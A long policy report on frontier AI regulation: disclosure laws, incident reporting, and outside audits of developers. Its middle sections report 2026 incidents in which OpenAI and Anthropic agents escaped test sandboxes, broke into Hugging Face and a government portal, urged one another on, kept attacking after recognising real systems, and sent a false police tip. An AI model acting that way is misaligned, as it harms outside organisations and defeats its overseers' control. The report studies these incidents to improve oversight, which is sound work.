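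OpenAI had written the disputed passage itself. A developer that commits to a clear threshold can be fined for crossing it, but it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The law may therefore push companies towards vaguer frameworks, which would be less useful to people writing standards. A minimum level of detail set by the state would counter this. Only California's attorney general can bring a case. In New York, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

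### Should disclosure come before detailed rules?

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that would have made developers take specified precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

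The report argues that the information asymmetry makes it hard for legislators to write good detailed rules, so a government should begin with measures that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, incident reports, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, and use what it learns to decide on further rules. One of its historical examples is tobacco. Manufacturers' own research had linked smoking to disease, but they publicly disputed the link for decades, and regulation came much later than it could have. The report also warns against waiting for conclusive proof of harm, because early choices about a technology become hard to reverse.

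This is a good argument for requiring disclosure early, but a weaker one for postponing every other rule. For example, it doesn't take a year of incident reports to decide that a company should protect its model weights from theft. An evidence-gathering law also works only if the evidence is usable, and SB 53's summaries often won't be.

Critics often complain that disclosure laws produce formalities that lawyers write and nobody reads. The 2023 commitments give this some support, because companies did best on the promises that demanded little of them. Supporters can answer that SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so companies now take some legal risk when they put a reassuring sentence in a system card. The Midas Project also found a possible violation by comparing two of OpenAI's documents, so at least one outsider was reading them. But a reader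 who has only the published documents can only catch contradictions between them, whereas an auditor with access to the logs could tell whether they are true.

Developers also worry about revealing too much. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights, for instance, would help a thief. Both states therefore let developers remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Wang and colleagues scored companies on three questions about weight security. At least one company had published something on each question, so the eleven that scored zero could probably have said more without helping a thief. The weakness of the American approach is that the developer first decides what is too sensitive, and no official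 automatically sees the original. The EU handles this better because its AI Office gets the full version.

These laws are lighter on developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Their reports on new models need contain only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents, but the main penalty sections in both states apply only to large ones. The exemption has a drawback, because lower revenue does not make a developer's model safer. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. Extending the penalties for breaching the incident-reporting duty to every frontier developer would be a modest first step, because a firm with no incidents would have nothing to file.

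### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

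## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the reporting rules that followed

California's new duty to report AI incidents mostly covers events that kill or injure people. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, opened files they had no right to see, and sent a false tip to the police. None of these incidents killed or injured anyone. The companies largely decided whom to tell and how quickly. Some of those affected waited months to be told, and the American and Australian governments then demanded faster notice.

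### Four incidents and their dates

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, and some searched for answers online. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to a swarm of AI agents. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

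The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity in its research systems, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that it had found an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

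The Australian incident was smaller and took much longer to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent was gathering figures on Australian health spending when a government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its request. The agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files, though officials believe it saw no patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September, as Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*.

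In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted 20 visa applications through forms on the US State Department's live website. All were incomplete and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Another model, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used a web form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

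| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Australian health portal (OpenAI) | Visa applications (Anthropic) | False homicide tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | 19 in August 2025, 1 in May 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Who found it | Hugging Face found the intrusion, OpenAI its source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Developer's discovery | 19–20 July | August | Late September 2026 | 28 September |
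| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September, by the prime minister | 9 October | 9 October |
| From event to notice | 10 days | 84 days | About 14 months for the first 19, about 5 for the last | 81 days |
| Part of that after discovery | 1 day | 10 to 40 days | 1 to 2 weeks or so | 9 days |

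The exact June date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The visa dates come from a State Department official quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), and the Philadelphia dates come from the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier case. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, closely paralleling the attack on Hugging Face. By 5 September OpenAI was promising to share within weeks a framework for reporting such escapes, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

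### Finding an incident took longer than reporting it

The time before a victim hears of an incident has two parts:

delay = time to discover + time to notify

The false tip took 72 days to detect and another 9 to report, 81 days in all. Philadelphia's police called a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery, like the one New York will apply to critical incidents, would have brought the notice forward by only six days. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case. It would have made much difference only in the Australian case, where it would have cut the 84-day delay by 7 to 37 days.

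A deadline that starts at discovery also favours developers that never search their logs, because their deadline never starts. The rule for pilots avoids this because their ten days can begin when they should have known of a violation. A rule for AI developers could set a time limit for searching the records of any run in which an agent might have reached the internet. If Anthropic had searched within 30 days and given notice within another three, the police would have heard by 20 August, and the State Department would have learned of the first 19 applications by early October 2025, a year before it did.

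The rule also has to say whose knowledge counts. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and agents reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage of that server on 5 July did not know this. They closed some security holes, rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. American nuclear regulators made a similar mistake when they filed the near miss at Davis-Besse under "valve malfunction".

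OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). NHTSA counts the deadline for a crash report from when a company hears of the crash from any source. Under a similar rule that covered near misses, OpenAI would have owed a report by about the beginning of June. Nobody can know whether that report would have prevented the attack, but someone would have had to record that agents were leaving a closed environment, and that alone might have alerted the people who restarted the tests.

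### How one disclosure exposed the others

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all such tests that day, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents in which its models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

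Anthropic then widened the search to less serious behaviour and found most of the October cases in that review. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the visa applications of August 2025 might still be unread in a log. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's disclosure helping another find its own failures, and it took three days. If OpenAI had published the wiki incident promptly, other developers would have had a reason to look sooner.

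Anthropic also reported that the three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This figure is misleading as a failure rate because all six runs used an outside partner's test environment, which had an internet connection that neither company knew about. In four of them, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. If only 1,000 of the runs had such an open connection, the relevant rate would be 6 in 1,000. A useful report would give the number of runs in which the failure was possible.

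The two companies' agents also reached the internet for different reasons. OpenAI's broke through a barrier using a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's found an open path after being told there was none. A standard needs a test of the agent for the first problem and an inspection of the sandbox for the second. If a report recorded only that "the agent reached the internet", a standard-writer would not know which to prescribe.

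Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct fits what their developers intend. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic and only partly right, because the model needed fixing as well as the sandbox. In all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

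### What Washington and Canberra demanded

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in a statement that companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site otherwise sympathetic to the administration's aims, pointed out that the statement included no penalty. It also set out no reporting procedure. In November the White House was discussing national reporting standards, which could include both.

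A demand may have some force even without a stated fine. In June the government had used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, so developers have reason to keep the White House informed. But a vague threat from the White House mainly encourages developers to brief officials there. It does much less to help a small company whose server an agent has entered, unless somebody checks that the company has been told.

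Australia has been more specific. A review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government accepted all of them and announced that it would legislate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to

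- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment,
- identify and manage serious risks from their models,
- allow independent evaluation,
- notify the government rapidly of incidents,
- publish safety and security frameworks, and
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, what would count as an incident, what "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties would be.

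The review also recommended considering compulsory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents caused by agents. It asked the government to explore protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had gone further in a letter of 12 October, recommending that Australia extend its limited-use protections to AI companies that volunteer information. The government had accepted the review's milder recommendation, but the November announcement did not mention this protection.

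The announcement also promised that officials would consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI model's misconduct, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story. The story also reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation into the June incident because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, Australia's first response to its best-known AI incident is a set of rules for future incidents.

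### What should count as an incident

A definition based on injury would miss all four cases in the table. One based on unauthorised access would cover the first two but not the visa applications or the homicide tip, because anyone may fill in those forms. One based on disobeying instructions might not cover the homicide tip either. The model that wrote it had been told not to log in or share personal information, but its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

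A better definition would include any action on an outsider's system that the developer did not intend or the system's owner did not permit. It would apply whether or not a spam filter worked, and it would cover all four cases and the July accident at UK AISI.

The drawback is the number of reports this definition would require. Several Anthropic models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which fits the definition. A separate report on each instance would bury the serious cases, much as reports from other nuclear plants piled up before Three Mile Island. Developers could report such minor events as a monthly total, along with the number of runs in which they could have occurred. They would have to file a full report and notify the owner immediately only when an agent had entered a system, taken data, changed something or deceived a person.

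Near misses need their own list, because by definition no outsider will complain about them. OpenAI's technical report contains the start of one. The company is writing rules for when staff must escalate a model's behaviour, and its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The agents' conduct in May would have met the first two. A regulator could adopt this list now and add to it as new kinds of failure appear. But the examples describe the last accident, and none of them covers a false tip to the police.

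### Who receives the report

OpenAI's notice to Australia arrived in a general inbox, and the agency later passed it to the government's cybersecurity centre. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, but the government was not formally told of the incident then. OpenAI bears most of the blame, but there was also no obvious place to report such an incident. A reporting rule therefore has to name a recipient that is staffed at all hours.

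Incident reports will need to go to more than one recipient. The owner of the affected system needs to know first, to change passwords and check for damage. The regulator needs the facts to decide whether to act. People who write tests need to know why the agent behaved as it did, but they can wait some weeks and don't need the owner's name. Anthropic left most of the affected organisations out of its October report, partly at their request, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

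The developer's name is harder to hide because there are few frontier developers. This hardly matters for a serious incident, because the company will usually have to go public anyway. For near misses, a central body could circulate a description of the situation without the transcript: an agent with a task it couldn't solve, a shared server, and messages from other agents. Engineers at another company can recreate that situation and learn from it without knowing where it happened.

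### Protection for companies and justice for victims

A company legally required to report still chooses how much to explain. If regulators and plaintiffs can use every sentence against it, its lawyers will make the report as short as the law allows. Limited-use protection is meant to encourage a fuller explanation by restricting that use.

The earlier example of the reporting inequality shows why protection and fines for silence work better together. In that example, a report was worth $1 million to the company but carried an expected penalty of $5 million. If protection cuts the chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 4%, the expected penalty falls to $2 million, and the company still stays silent. If silence instead carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, reporting is worth $3 million, which is still less than the $5 million penalty. With both measures, reporting is worth $3 million and carries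 an expected penalty of $2 million, so the company reports.

The objection is that a pilot who reports an honest mistake gained little from making it, while an AI company may have saved time and money by running tests without proper supervision. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems because of OpenAI's test. If protection kept it from recovering its losses, Hugging Face would bear the cost of encouraging OpenAI to report. The protection for pilots also excludes accidents and crimes, and an AI version with the same exclusions would leave out the incidents that test writers could learn most from.

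A reasonable compromise is to protect the developer's analysis of an incident but not the facts. The developer would have to state what its agent did, when, to whose system and with what result, and anyone could use those facts against it. The regulator could not use the developer's explanation of the cause to penalise it, but could still investigate independently. American law already does something similar after air crashes, keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but letting victims' families prove the same facts with other evidence.

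A company could try to abuse this division by moving an embarrassing fact into the protected part. To limit this, a company would lose its protection if it reported late, misled the authorities, or had failed to fix a fault it already knew about. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Australian case. Companies would also have to preserve the full record of an incident so that an independent investigator could check their explanation.

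Australia should settle this before it creates a criminal offence. The risk of prosecution greatly increases what a company stands to lose by reporting (L in the inequality), so a law that created the offence without the protection could leave the government knowing less than it does now.

### The 2015 Act and a centre for sharing warnings

American companies already have some protection when they exchange information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods, a security flaw or the address of a server used in an attack. A company that follows the Act's rules cannot be sued for sharing these indicators, and the exchange is exempt from antitrust law and from public-records requests. Regulators may not use the shared information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. Companies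 must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

The Act's protection covers only the sharing of information, so a victim can still sue over the break-in. It would cover much of what OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other on 20 July about stolen credentials and server names. It fits the rest of OpenAI's findings less well, because an account of how training had encouraged the agents to cheat is hardly an indicator of a cyber threat, and a false homicide tip isn't one at all. The Act therefore helps people who defend networks far more than people who write safety tests.

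The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. That date has passed, so a company that wants to rely on the Act must first check whether Congress has renewed it. Lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent exchange of sensitive information under a law that keeps expiring.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to pass warnings about AI security threats to the operators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI. Banks have run a centre of this kind since 1999.

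Such a centre might have shortened the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI made contact as a worried customer on 17 July, neither company knew they were looking at the same attack. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server name by then and given it to a central body, someone could have made the connection that day. Two days' warning could have been enough to stop the test before the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

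A centre could also approve investigators in advance. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own computers.

As proposed, though, the centre would warn power companies and hospitals but would not pass on lessons to the people who write tests. To do that, it would have to send NIST and other standards bodies a description of each incident a few weeks later, with the names removed. It would also need analysts like INPO's to pick out what matters.

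### From the Hugging Face report to a test

OpenAI's detailed account of the incident shows what that second product could contain. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). A safety test made up only of solvable tasks would have missed most of the problem.

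Many of the agents already had the hidden answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents also influenced one another. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Each of these findings suggests a condition that a test should vary.

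| What OpenAI found | What the test should vary |
|---|---|
| Agents mostly sought help with tasks that no model had solved | Solvable and impossible tasks, with a clear option to give up |
| Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board | A short and a long limit on reasoning |
| Agents took on goals from one another | No message, or a message from another agent offering a way out |
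| The models ran with reduced safeguards | Safeguards on and off |

The tester would simulate everything outside the sandbox and record whether the agent tried to leave, whether it followed the other agent's suggestion, and whether it stopped and reported the gap. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra already covers some of this, but changing one condition at a time would show which one causes the unwanted behavior.

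The four conditions give 16 combinations, so 300 runs of each would take 4,800 runs. If a combination had no escapes, the rule of three would put its true escape rate at about 1% or less. That limit is too coarse for the versions customers use. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, 300 runs would have only a 26% chance of showing a failure. Running the eight combinations with safeguards 3,000 times each would bring the total to 26,400 runs. That is a lot for a university, but Anthropic had more than five times as many to review in July.

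OpenAI could give all of this information to a standards body without helping an attacker, because it doesn't require sharing the code the agents used or the names of the flaws they exploited.

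## Access for outside researchers and auditors

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Even so, they saw records that outsiders normally can't check for themselves. Most people who test AI models, apart from government testers and a few specialist organisations, have the same access as any customer.

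### What developers publish

Researchers without special access start from what the developer has published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much each company discloses, using 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets a point for each question it has adequately answered. One question is how the developer acquired its training data. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, quotes a system card in which Anthropic lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and material it generated itself.

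The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The companies added that year, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how their models were used after release. The score measures only openness, so a company that fully described a dangerous model would score well.

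### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | A claim the researcher can check | A claim the researcher cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product refuses to help with a cyberattack | The model would also refuse without its filters |
| Deeper model access, such as versions without filters | The model refuses even with its filters off | The company tested this version before its own staff used it |
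| Internal documents and interviews | The company's records support its published account of its tests | The records are complete, and staff follow the written procedures |
| Working inside the company | Staff followed the release procedure for a particular model | Nobody is deliberately hiding a model or a training run |

None of these checks gives certainty. A refusal rate, for instance, covers only the kinds of request that the researcher tried.

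Outside reviewers can learn a good deal from a developer's documents. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For a later model, METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of the risk report and judged the redactions against four criteria. This kind of review partly fills a gap in California's law, under which no official automatically sees what a developer has removed.

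The terms of a review also affect what readers can learn from it. Developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw at any point, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could leave before publication, much as drug companies once left failed trials unpublished. Developers could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

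Outside researchers who work inside a company can discover problems that no test of its product would reveal. One employee each from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, as METR reported in October 2026. They also found that, when their work began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error.

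### Four levels of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose turning such one-off reviews into regular audits. They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so a test of the public product does not meet this definition.

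The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; about $1 million or more | Test logs, decision records, safety cases and staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs |
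| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of its tests and confirm that they are examining the model customers use. Only levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

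They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. The public chatbot may be well protected while engineers use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. A finding can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Each audit should state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change.

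To keep access secure, auditors could work on the company's premises or on computers the company monitors. A closed testing environment would keep auditors from taking secrets out, and keep the company from watching the tests and training its model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The independence terms are similar to those in financial auditing. A lead auditor may not own shares in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. Audit firms should not rely too heavily on one client, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors should record its objections. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditors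 had confirmed was fair.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. SE Gyges quotes the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

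Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object publicly to redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR said its report would describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

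Other evaluators get less access under the three tiers Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

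METR's arrangement seems to fall between levels 2 and 3 of the audit proposal. The team can see much more than a few documents, but level 3 would give it access to all parts of every model and the authority to examine any decision. By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. Its list of publications to that date includes no separate report by the embedded team.

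### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
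- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These investigations are useful, but they fall short of Altman's promise. None of them checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is the main job Amodei described. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chooses which employees some assessors may interview and in many cases approves each member of the team. Apollo may publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

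OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Protection for people who find flaws

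Independent researchers who have no agreement with a developer face legal risks as well as limited access. Terms of service often forbid attempts to make a model produce harmful output, which a safety researcher may need to do. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Some tests work only if the researcher breaks the rules without warning the company. For example, a researcher using special accounts provided by the company can't test whether it would notice a criminal splitting a harmful task among several ordinary accounts.

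Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for good-faith testing that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A small audit firm could be ruined by a lawsuit over an honest finding that hurt a developer's share price, and might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But the protection should not be so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when an audited system causes harm.

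*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a shared procedure for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for those who report them. Shared infrastructure would then pass each report to every company that might be affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so if a researcher alerts only one developer, the warning may stop there, as the Davis-Besse warnings did at Babcock & Wilcox. The form should also record how many times the researcher tried the prompt and how often it worked.

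### When secret tests measure something else

Outside evaluators often keep their test questions private so that developers cannot train models to answer them. Dave and colleagues simulated how this might affect the market. The simulation includes six developers, a test designer, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the developers, regulator and funders, and in others everyone follows fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 rounds, in which developers decide what to improve, the designer publishes scores, and customers and funders respond.

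Each simulated AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Its expected test score is

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

where c is the strength of each ability and w is the weight that the test gives it. Customer satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what customers need. The researchers measured the gap between score and satisfaction when the questions and weights were public and again when they were private.

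Making the tests private narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on the other three, in all ten runs with language models. In the 50 runs with fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine tests. The private tests rewarded a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on medical knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. A public test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives it a score of about 0.61. If the private version uses weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the score rises to about 0.67, although the model is no more useful to a doctor.

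The result depends heavily on the modellers' choice of which abilities each private test would reward. In the runs with fixed rules, this choice accounted for 93 to 96% of the change. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation cannot show that any real test has this problem. Dave and colleagues suggest using it to study audits and transparency laws too, but the only other comparison they have run, on evaluators' conflicts of interest, is small.

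As a precaution, auditors can run the public and private versions of a test on the same models and check whether the two versions rank them differently, before claiming that the private score is more trustworthy.

### Rules for the auditors themselves

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to an older standard for all firms that certify management systems. Under the older standard, a firm that has advised a client on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that client. Certificates last three years, with yearly checks in between. This schedule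 is reasonable for procedures, but a certificate does not establish how any particular model behaves.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, addresses the problem of speed with TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing. The company or its auditor makes each requirement measurable, collects the evidence automatically, and repeats the assessment at set intervals or when the system changes. Continuous auditing could quickly detect that someone has switched off a safeguard, but it is less likely to catch a failure that nobody thought to measure, such as an agent sending the police a false tip.

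Neither document was written specifically for audits of frontier developers. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is closer to that purpose. METR, Transluce and others founded the forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids fees that depend on the result, and lets evaluators choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues also want a public-private body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, like the board that the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. AI developers are planning their own accreditation scheme.

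### Four objections to private audits

An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this direct financial pressure because it takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Donors and other funders committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. However, METR depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic can withdraw. SE Gyges also points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together.

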